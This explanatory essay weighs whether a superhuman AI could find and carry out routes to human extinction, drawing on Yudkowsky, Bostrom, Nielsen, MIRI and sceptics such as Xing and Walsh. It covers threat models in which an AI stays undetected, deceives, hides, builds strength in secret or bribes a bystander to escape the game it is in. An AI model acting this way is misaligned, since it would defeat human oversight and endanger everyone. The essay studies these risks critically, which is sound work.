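# Whether superhuman AI could find and carry out routes to human extinction that people cannot

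## What is claimed and what sceptics object to

Some researchers argue that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction by a plan no person would think of or manage to carry out. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) singles out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* among earlier warnings of extinction by AI. Sceptics reply that the argument relies on fear of the unknown, and that its proponents never explain how greater intelligence would lead to physical harm.

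The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, where he had worked for four months after a longer period at its rival OpenAI. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes all three statements. Two days later, Coxon's post had over 150 million views, according to Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all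 by 2030*.

Hubinger also wrote, in a passage that NDTV reproduced, that the risk from present models is low. The worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon came closest to describing a mechanism in his thread when he predicted systems that can "hack anything, revolutionise any field overnight", and acquire real power and resources.

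Reporters asked how AI could cause human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) raised the question the next day. A week later, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story that Scripps News also ran, Brown (2026) asked how software could kill 8.3 billion people in ten years. Coxon had no ready answer. He wrote that he needed to work on this and that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reported.

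Forlini called the post vague and short of proof, but much of her complaint was that it lacked evidence that the companies had behaved badly, such as emails, screenshots and the names of projects to shut down. Coxon could have supplied all of this without explaining how people would die. The objection that extinction warnings lack such an explanation is older. In 2023, after hundreds of well-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer described such warnings as "notably light on details".

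Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. Soares gave Brown a few examples of how AI might cause extinction, such as through an automated biology laboratory or robots that build more robots. But by Brown's account, Soares doesn't think the specifics matter, because an AI that improves itself would arrive at methods that are, in Brown's phrase, beyond human imagination. Soares worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Listing dangerous things that AI cannot reach today does little to answer that worry.

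Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, calls this sort of thing "handwaving". Xing doesn't mind handwaving in conversation or debate, but told Brown that legislation requires a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences. Xing also gave a reason to expect that chain to be hard to build. Blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available online, yet the weapons are not widespread, which Xing credits to regulation, law enforcement and control of supply chains. Knowing how to make the weapons is the easy part. With a pathogen, Xing said, even assembly is like building Lego without instructions, because order and temperature matter and one misplaced piece brings down the whole model.

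Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, has a label for Soares's kind of answer: "We'll never know". In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Walsh sorts the scenarios into five, from the vaguest to the most precise. After "We'll never know" come an AI that turns everything into paperclips because someone designed it to make paperclips, then bioweapons, then nuclear war, and finally people wrecking their own societies with AI's help. Walsh would argue that the same order runs from least to most probable. (It needn't. "Some plan that nobody has described" covers a great many plans, and a vague category can be likelier than a precise one.)

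Walsh calls the first entry an annoying catch-22, since only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, and compares it to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. But thermonuclear war is possible even though the dog can't imagine it, so the comparison also supports the idea that AI could find routes people can't. Walsh's objection is about timing. He writes that superintelligence is perhaps still some distance away, though he grants that AI recently solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics.

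### What the terms mean

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses the weaker term "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable person. The difference matters because Grace's outline of the standard argument includes two versions of rapid destruction. Either AI becomes exceptionally intelligent, or highly destructive ideas are just beyond what humans can think of, so a mind only slightly better than a human's could find them. Grace also outlines a slow version, in which AI systems gradually gain power and resources because they are better at it than people are, and none of this needs to be hidden from anyone.

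An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. People in this debate shift between the two meanings. Soares means extinction, "the last human drawing the last breath". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has joined its board, expects that without more robust alignment people would permanently lose control of superintelligence, after which "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A permanent loss of control could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. Axios reports that others use "doom" for the collapse of civilisation, which might or might not be permanent. A route that could lead to one of these outcomes may fall well short of causing another.

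The term "hidden route" covers two quite different kinds of plan for causing such a catastrophe. In the first, people cannot think of the plan at all, like Walsh's dog. In the second, they can think of it but lack the speed, coordination or skill to carry it out.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, Nintil's essay on AI risk, sets aside scenarios that give an AI near-magical powers, such as the ability to convince anyone of anything. Its author found these hard to reason about because the powers might run into physical limits. The essay concentrates instead on fast reactions, perfect recall of all public data, and superior planning, including courses of action too complex for people to plan in a reasonable time, "let alone execute".

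In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a harm far short of extinction. He said that within months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of machines controlled by malicious software. According to Gulf News's account of the warning, the damage could run to billions of dollars. Security engineers already know about botnets, so the novelty would lie in the scale and speed of the attack.

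Xing's charge of handwaving applies mostly to the first sense. If a plan is hidden only in the second sense, a sceptic can ask to see it and an expert can go through it step by step.

### Existence, discovery and execution

Whether an AI would want to harm anyone is a separate question from whether it could cause human extinction. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares listed about five questions that people start with, among them whether AIs can get smarter, why they would want weird things, and how they would kill us. Only the last concerns routes to extinction. Researchers at RAND, an American policy think tank, made the same distinction when they studied AI and extinction. One of them wrote in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed and left aside whether it would try.

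So suppose there is a system that is hostile to people, or indifferent to whether they survive. Three more things have to hold before it causes a catastrophe. A route has to exist, meaning that the laws of nature and the state of the world allow some sequence of actions that ends that way. The AI has to find the route. And it has to carry the route out, with the means it has, before anyone stops it. Call these existence, discovery and execution. Granted the hostile system, then:

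P(catastrophe) = P(exists) × P(found, if it exists) × P(carried out, if found)

Each term in the formula is conditional on the earlier ones, so the formula doesn't assume that the three are independent. They surely aren't, since whatever makes an AI good at finding plans probably helps it carry them out. Where there are many routes, "found" means that the AI finds at least one, and "carried out" means that it completes at least one of those it found.

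An example with invented numbers shows why the split is useful. Suppose Ann thinks a route almost certainly exists (0.9) and an AI would probably find it (0.8), but would almost certainly fail to carry it out (0.1 chance of success). Bob thinks there is probably no route (0.1 chance that one exists), but that if there were one, an AI would probably find it (0.8) and carry it out (0.9). Multiplying the three estimates gives 7.2% for both of them. Because they disagree about two of the three, an experiment that changed Ann's mind might not change Bob's.

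Nobody doubts that an AI could find a plan that people have already written down, such as Xing's chemical weapons. The dispute is over whether the plan would work and whether an AI could carry it out. For a plan hidden in the first sense, all three questions are open. Soares's phrase about starting from almost nothing is largely a claim about execution. It means that an AI with no army, laboratory or money could make up for the lack by being clever. Yudkowsky and Soares take up that problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the web page for the book's chapter "We'd Lose", lists among the book's questions how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop.

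Evidence usually bears on only one or two of the terms. An AI's proof of a theorem that had defeated mathematicians is evidence about discovery, but very little evidence about whether an AI could run a laboratory unnoticed. Games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces are evidence about execution when everybody knows the rules. Trials in which AI agents act on real computer systems are also evidence about execution, but with messier rules. Theoretical arguments about how many plans there are and how hard they are to search through concern existence and discovery.

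Studies of particular scenarios test whether routes to extinction exist and could be carried out, but they cover only routes that people already know about. The RAND team, for example, started from nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Historical cases can be evidence on either of these questions or on whether an AI could find such routes, depending on the case. A forecaster's single percentage estimates the product of all three probabilities, usually multiplied by the chances that someone builds such a system and that it turns out hostile. Hubinger's figure is an estimate of this kind, and Axios adds that people inside a lab can use a number like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

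### The sceptical case

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, uses the term "how-skeptics" for people who accept that superintelligence may arrive but doubt that it could take over or destroy the world. In a UK poll that the post cites, 34% of the respondents who put the risk below 1% said that AI would not be able to defeat humanity, and 35% said that it would not want to. The how-skeptics' case, combined from the post and from the critics of September 2026, is roughly as follows.

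One objection is that human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can do. On this view, the best strategies possible in theory don't go much further than the best that people have already seen, and there are no "secret paths" left that would give their finder unprecedented powers. A mind far above the human level would consider the same options and meet the same obstacles, so it would find no "one simple trick" for ending the world. Even if something were left to find, thinking alone might not be enough to find it, because science may reach its limits early or may need extensive physical resources. Xing says drug design would be very easy if getting biology to work were just a matter of having the pieces.

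Sceptics also question whether intelligence would give a machine power in the physical world, since the most intelligent humans are not the most powerful ones. In Walsh's example, a paperclip factory would need planning permission and would then have to overcome court challenges and activists standing in front of the bulldozers. People control the hardware and can build in off-switches. An AI that is smarter than any individual may still not be smarter than all of humanity combined, and it may share the world with other AIs that have their own reasons to preserve the existing system of law and property. To cause extinction, it would have to overcome all these obstacles everywhere and kill even the last survivors.

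The sceptic needs only one of these objections to be decisive, and several half-convincing ones add up because, as the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* puts it, "probabilities multiply". If five objections are independent and each has even odds of being decisive, the chance that all five fail is one in 32, or about 3%. But if they either all succeed or all fail, for example because they rest on the same low estimate of what intelligence can do, that chance is still one half.

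Some objections concern the standard of argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Brown that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and a method beyond human imagination gives a critic little to test. Other objections concern whose word should count. Axios said it was reckless to dismiss people who have seen models that the public hasn't, though it called their warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". Ball is dismayed by that kind of deference, which assumes that whoever makes the technology must know best.

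The answer probably differs from term to term. Working at an AI company may well give a researcher early knowledge of what models can discover, but it gives no special knowledge of epidemics or missile silos. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who sits on the science and security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, told Brown that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons.

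In MIT Technology Review's *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*, the Japanese edition of a September 2026 Q&A with readers, Grace Huckins calls extinction by AI unlikely but takes it seriously, because the doomers' predictions about AI capabilities and alignment have been uncomfortably accurate in the last few years. Huckins's colleague Will Douglas Heaven answers that AI will not kill everyone. As paraphrased in Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, the argument is that there is no realistic pathway to extinction grounded in present-day AI capabilities. Hubinger had said much the same about present-day models.

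## Why a more capable mind might find routes people cannot foresee

Most of the theory behind hidden routes comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote much of it up in the 2010s for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. It starts from chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict its moves unaided, and that goes for the engineers who built it. Yudkowsky named this principle after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* he restricts it to domains too complicated for perfect play. (Vinge had met the problem as an author. When he attempted a story about a greater-than-human mind, the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else.")

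Vingean unpredictability is our inability to predict exactly what a more capable mind will do, and it can hold even when we can confidently predict the result. Deep Blue's engineers knew that it would steer towards won positions, and they could expect it to reach them against most opponents. In Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky shows how odd this combination is by imagining a second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both programs, but you would expect Deep Blue to be more likely to win the game.

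Suppose, for illustration, that on each of 40 moves you give a 5% chance to moves that look to you like blunders. RandomBlue has only a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through the game without playing one, and you benefit when it does play one. If your odds are well calibrated, Deep Blue plays about as many of these moves as RandomBlue, but when Deep Blue plays one, you have probably missed something and are worse off than you thought.

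A commenter on *Vinge's Principle* objected that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but it would take an unfeasible amount of time. People know all the rules of chess but can't follow their consequences far enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The rules of chess fix the outcome of every line of play, and a stronger player knows more of those outcomes, but nobody can see them all, and neither can Stockfish, today's leading chess program. Similarly, even a complete list of the laws of nature would not list everything those laws allow, which bears on the sceptics' claim that no secret paths remain.

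### Strategies that people cannot check

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. The classic cause is greater intelligence, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says a program can also be uncontainable because it searches possibilities that people handle badly, even if it is worse than people overall. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI doing something surprising can be read this way, so surprise alone is poor evidence of superior skill.

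He also concedes that in some domains a more capable mind cannot find moves that people would miss. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a program playing the game runs on a physical machine, so it may have options outside the game, such as using its transistors as a radio to reach the internet and offering a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

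Strong uncontainability is a more extreme condition, in which people wouldn't expect the strategy to work even if someone showed it to them, because it uses facts they lack. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in the 10th century guessing how a person in the 20th might cool a house. The 10th-century person could suggest sensible ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room, but being cleverer wouldn't be enough for them to think of an air conditioner. Even with an exact blueprint, they would have no reason to expect the machine to cool anything until they learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

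(With patience, someone could explain an air conditioner to that observer. Nobody could explain it to a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a superintelligence would have powers that are beyond explanation to us in the same way.)

An expert who checked a plan of this kind step by step might well judge it harmless. So it matters whether we should expect an AI to make such plans, and Yudkowsky gives arguments on both sides.

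A more capable mind might find unforeseen routes in domains that are rich and only partly known. Human psychology is complicated, for example, and the ways people have already found to exploit it often came as surprises. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although the same species lived in both, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

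However, some domains look thoroughly understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe, also gives weak evidence about what the most powerful possible agents can do. For example, if faster-than-light travel were possible, the absence of visitors would be even harder to explain.

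Neither of these is much evidence against a route to extinction. Chemistry rules out some outcomes, but it permits killing people, so knowing its rules tells us little about how many ways there are to do it. The Fermi argument has some force against faster-than-light travel but none against a technology that wipes out its makers and then stops, since that would also leave us seeing no sign of other civilizations.

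The air conditioner is better evidence that routes people cannot foresee exist than that a more capable mind could find them or carry them out. The facts it depends on were already true in the 10th century, when nobody knew them. People in the 20th century knew them because they had the results of a thousand years of experiment and industry, not because they had better brains. And a 20th-century engineer sent back to the year 950 with all the necessary knowledge would find no electricity supply, no refrigerant and nobody who could make a compressor.

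### Whether such routes exist

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) addresses whether such routes exist by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly helps people, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Leaving it would take far more preventive policing and global governance than exist today.

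The simplest case is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the few actors with apocalyptic motives make devastation extremely likely. Bostrom nicknames this case "easy nukes", and *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum post of extracts, reproduces his definition.

The threshold for "devastation" here is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no route to extinction existed.

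Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that humanity seems to have drawn no black ball so far, but that if there is one in the urn and research continues, people will eventually pull it out. This also assumes that people will get through enough of the urn. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute who used to work on quantum computing, doubts that they will. He argues in *Which Future?* (2026) that the number of possible designs explodes as technology advances, so almost all possible technologies will never be invented. The technologies that people never invent may include black balls.

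AI would speed up the drawing of balls from the urn. In an invented example where one ball in a million is black and people draw a thousand balls a decade, their chance of drawing a black one is about 0.1% per decade. Nielsen suggests that superintelligence might discover unknown threats a hundred times faster than people do, or more. At a hundred times the speed, the chance rises to about 9.5% per decade. Both figures assume random draws, and an AI that searched for black balls would presumably be more likely to find one.

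In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy, and that could end humanity or kill more than, say, 90% of people. Nobody knows of one, according to Nielsen, but candidates include mirror bacteria and an engineered virus that combines several dangerous properties. Viruses with each of these properties exist, but whether one virus could have them all is uncertain.

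Nielsen agrees with a sceptic that this worry is really about scientific ingenuity in general. Whether recipes for ruin exist is first a question about the universe and technology, and only then about AI. Superintelligence matters because it might quickly find what people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. Nielsen (2023) put this more bluntly in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, as a question that may have an answer humanity is "(currently and fortunately) too stupid" to give.

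A recipe for ruin is "cheap and easy" by definition, so it doesn't require laboratories, much money or many staff. If one exists and an AI finds it, execution is nearly guaranteed. But the same definition makes recipes for ruin rarer than routes to extinction in general, so someone can think there is probably some way to kill everyone without thinking there is probably a cheap and easy one.

Nielsen considers it "very likely" that superintelligence would find recipes for human extinction, but admits that intuitions about this depend heavily on a person's expertise and that a few examples rarely change them. He prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026 bioengineering had plausibly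 put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors, far more cheaply. This worrying trend is some evidence that destruction will get cheaper still, but three examples are too few to show how far it will go.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed a more practical response to Bostrom in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, which argues for a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Such a map might well reveal routes that people have missed because nobody looked. It would help much less with a route that depends on undiscovered facts, because that route would fall in one of the map's blank areas.

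### When only one route has to work

If there are many routes, an AI needn't be confident in any particular one. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk from AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a superintelligence could prepare and attempt many approaches to takeover at once, and that "only one of them needs to work".

If there are enough independent routes, at least one is very likely to work, even if each is unlikely to. Suppose there are 100 routes, each with a 1% chance of working, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%. With 300 such routes, it is about 95%.

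But the independence assumption is doing most of this, and it is hard to believe. Routes have requirements in common. Perhaps all of them need the AI to run a factory or a laboratory without anyone noticing. Let s be the probability that this shared requirement is met, and suppose that no route works unless it is. If each route still has a 1% chance overall, its chance once the requirement is met is 0.01/s, and

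P(at least one works) = s × [1 − (1 − 0.01/s)^100]

| Chance that the shared requirement is met | Each route's chance if it is met | Chance that at least one of 100 works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 63% |
| 50% | 2% | 43% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

Every row has 100 routes with a 1% chance each, but the chance that at least one works ranges from 63% down to 1%. Adding more routes can't raise that chance above s, the chance of meeting the requirement they share. If a thousand plans all need the same secret laboratory, the chance that any of them works is no higher than the chance of getting the laboratory.

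Trying many routes at once also raises the risk of exposure. If each of 100 attempts carries an independent 1% risk of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one exposes it is also 63%. MIRI expects a superintelligence to stay undetected, or to make itself indispensable, until it can strike decisively. If so, the exposure risk might be tiny, but then the argument depends more on stealth than on the number of routes. An AI that could tell good plans from bad ones might do better to try only one.

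The sceptics used the same arithmetic in the other direction when they pointed out that several half-convincing objections add up. Each side treats the other's position as a series of claims that must all hold. Rob Bensinger discusses this in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a short statement of the basics behind Yudkowsky's longer *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which focuses more on specific technical problems. Bensinger quotes Jack Rabuck, who noticed that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought extinction required a series of things to go wrong, whereas Yudkowsky thought survival required a series of things to go right.

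Bensinger also considers the objection that someone with dozens of arguments for disaster may be making one unnoticed error that undermines many of them. He is sympathetic to it, but replies that the core concern is simple enough to state in a tweet and that many more paths lead to disaster than to a good outcome. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that you can't give yourself even odds of winning the lottery on the grounds that either you win or you don't. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats ignorance as grounds for a 50% chance, but it does little to answer the objection about shared errors. A shared error can make a large number of paths look like stronger evidence than it is.

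### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a prediction by separating "hard calls" from "easy calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of the book's examples. We can be almost sure that your lottery ticket won't win, even though we don't know which numbers will come up, and we know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, even though we can't say where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

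AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents the argument that it is easy to predict that a superintelligence would defeat us, but hard to predict what strategy it would use or what technologies it would invent. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that although the exact devices are difficult to predict, it is easier to predict that they would come close to the limits of physics.

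In *The Problem*, MIRI's researchers argue that nothing stops AI at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to far surpassing every human player in three days. As a minimum, the researchers picture a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, making about two hundred years of scientific progress every week. They argue that it would beat humanity for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

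MIRI then qualifies this by noting that new technologies often need testing, and that a car that goes a hundred times faster doesn't let you do your grocery shopping a hundred times faster. The researchers answer that a fast thinker could work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments. These are reasonable ways to save time, but the researchers don't estimate how long testing would still take. Two hundred years a week is a rate of thinking, and the comparison between armies holds only if technology advances at close to that rate.

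Humans can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads. Bensinger argues that a mind that could hold thousands of mathematical structures in view at once might notice connections that people never would. Speed alone would only bring forward discoveries that people might have made eventually.

Soares has an evolutionary argument for the same conclusion. He told the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, yet only humans have walked on the moon. A small difference in brains led to a difference in kind in what the two species can do. But this is a single example, and humans with much the same brains spent a very long time building up knowledge before the moon landing. Nobody knows whether there are further thresholds above human intelligence, and Soares himself says we don't know where they would be.

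An AI could cause extinction without aiming to. MIRI's researchers think that waste products and heat from a fast-growing population of self-replicating machines could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The machines would be the part people couldn't foresee, since they would kill us through ordinary physics.

Some writers reach a similar conclusion from weaker premises. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* starts from a large number of systems with human-like research and planning abilities that coordinate against humanity. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* assumes even less. It requires only an AI that makes slightly but consistently better decisions than any combination of people opposed to it. Neither argument needs a plan that people couldn't think of, but both need the AI to be better at carrying plans out. A sceptic who doubts that would have the same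 objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument.

### From unpredictable moves to a predictable win

RandomBlue's moves are exactly as hard to predict as Deep Blue's, but RandomBlue loses. So our inability to predict a player's moves doesn't show that it will win. We are confident in Deep Blue and Stockfish mostly because of how they choose their moves and the games they have won. Superintelligence has no record of games, so confidence that it would win has to rest on an argument that conflict with humanity resembles chess in the ways that matter.

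We can expect a more capable mind to win by moves we cannot foresee only if the contest rewards skill. Yudkowsky and Soares's lottery example is awkward for them here, because it is easy to predict that a ticket will lose even if a superintelligence bought it (and couldn't tamper with the draw). Conflict with humanity surely rewards skill more than a lottery does, but nobody has a list of the available moves or knows how much the result would depend on luck and delay.

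MIRI's researchers think this uncertainty favours the AI. They write that real life has so many more options than chess that we could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and still miss most of them. That is right about finding surprising attacks, but with more options a plan can also fail in more ways that the planner didn't model, and the extra options help the AI only if it can tell which of them will work.

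The prediction also depends on knowing the goal. Everyone knew that Deep Blue would try to win at chess, and if we grant that an AI is hostile, we know its goal too. If it is merely indifferent to people, the chess argument shows at most that it will achieve its goal, not whether people will survive. MIRI answers that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and that these resources include the air, water, food and sunlight that people live on. Yudkowsky similarly argues on Arbital that we could recognise an alien machine's superconducting cables as a good way to move electricity even if we didn't know the machine's purpose. So we may know something about what an agent will gather even when we don't know its goal.

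Finally, the outcome depends on the starting position. Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook is the most widely used, calls the world "a larger chess board" in an explanation that MIRI quotes. He says machines may one day make better moves on it than we do, and then "the assumption is that at some point we will lose". But the two sides in chess start with equal pieces, while an AI might start with some rented servers, against people who have the armies, the power stations and the off-switches.

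A more capable AI would have options that chess players don't. According to *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a smarter side with fewer resources would probably make alliances, deceive, hide and build up its strength in secret, none of which has a real equivalent in chess. People could also act in ways chess doesn't allow, by shutting down data centres or using other AIs against the first one. A large enough gap in capability between the AI and its opponents might make up for a very bad starting position, but Stockfish's wins from a level start don't show how large that gap would have to be.

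## Limits on what intelligence can predict, compute and learn without experiment

An AI acting in the world would have to work from slightly inaccurate measurements and without facts that nobody has measured, whereas a chess program knows the exact position and its moves always take effect. Some of the AI's searches would be too large to finish, and a long plan would give it many chances to fail. These limits hold for any mind, so a sceptic can rely on them without guessing how capable AI will become. People disagree about how much they would constrain an AI.

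### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives the best account of chaos as a limit on AI. It defines superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics, so any limit on such a mind also applies to weaker AI.

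Suppose the error in a forecast grows tenfold in each interval τ, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches some tolerance. Then

forecast horizon = τ × log10(tolerance ÷ initial error)

Suppose the error in a forecast grows tenfold in each interval τ. If the tolerable error is a thousand times the initial error, the forecast is good for 3τ. Measuring the initial state a million times more precisely makes the tolerable error a billion times the initial error, but extends the forecast only to 9τ. Heninger and Johnson call this "logarithmic returns".

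Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how quickly errors grow when you predict the path of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a frictionless table. Each disk is 2 cm in radius, and the disks are at least 5 cm apart. If the ball strikes a disk slightly to one side of where you expected, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the gap between the expected path and the real one widens until the next bounce. For disks of radius R a distance L apart, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least 2L/R, which here is 5. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom (10^-10 metres) grows to 2.4 cm (5^12 × 10^-10 metres). By then the ball could miss a disk that you expected it to hit in the middle.

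Nobody can start with a much smaller error than that, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. By the same calculation, someone who could place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict between three and four bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine more bounces.

Weather is the standard example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson say simulations cannot usefully predict it beyond about 10 days, but that figure is less certain than the one for pinball. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 extrapolation from an early computer model. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, an AI weather model, until the results matched the weather that followed. This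 cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

Vonich and Hakim knew the outcome when they chose the starting conditions, though, and nobody has shown how to find such conditions in advance. In a second model, the same conditions cut errors by at most 21%, so part of the correction was probably compensating for faults in GraphCast. They cite an estimate that making today's initial errors ten times smaller would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. The limit on predicting a chaotic system may therefore be higher than people think, but approaching it through better measurement is still slow.

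AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story in which an AI confined to a box says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, and so on until somebody has built the factories that kill us all. AI Impacts calls this sort of argument ridiculous because some event in the chain will depend on something chaotic, but adds that few people's worries about AI rest on such a plan.

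Chaos also limits how well an AI could manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on a copy of their brain and using the best one. AI Impacts puts the timescale of chaos in neurons at typically less than a second, so where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible copy would soon stop matching the original. But human con artists manipulate people without such copies, and AI Impacts accepts in *Chaos in Humans* (2023) that some behaviour is predictable long in advance. For example, we can predict that most of a city's commuters will go to work on Monday without simulating anyone's neurons.

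### Steering without a long forecast

Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that brings it back. He takes this as a sign of how limited prediction is. In a comment headed *The Power of Intelligence*, posted under a forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay, a reader draws nearly the opposite lesson, that intelligence is less about predicting things than about acting to make the outcomes you want more likely.

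Another commenter there calls chaotic systems "steerable", since a system that magnifies small errors also magnifies small pushes. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* demonstrates this with the equation x(n+1) = r × x(n) × (1 − x(n)), which is chaotic when r is 3.8. A controller that changed r by no more than 0.1% at a time could hold the system on cycles of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps, each for 2,000 steps. These cycles already existed in the system but were unstable, so it would have drifted away from them without the controller.

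*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on a much more realistic system, a simulated tropical cyclone. The controller received only noisy measurements of the storm. Every hour for 72 hours, it ran a hundred slightly different one-hour forecasts and used them to choose where to remove water vapour near the sea surface. The storm weakened in five of the six versions of the experiment, all but the one that allowed the smallest interventions. Some successful versions dried less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier proposal to cool the sea would have needed about 100,000.

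This is good evidence that frequently updated short forecasts can be enough for a task that seemed to need a long one. Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone can weaken a real storm, and their simulation isn't evidence of it. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) notes that no study had succeeded in controlling severe weather in the real world. The simulation also made control much easier by giving the controller new measurements from the whole storm every hour and letting it act anywhere an hour later.

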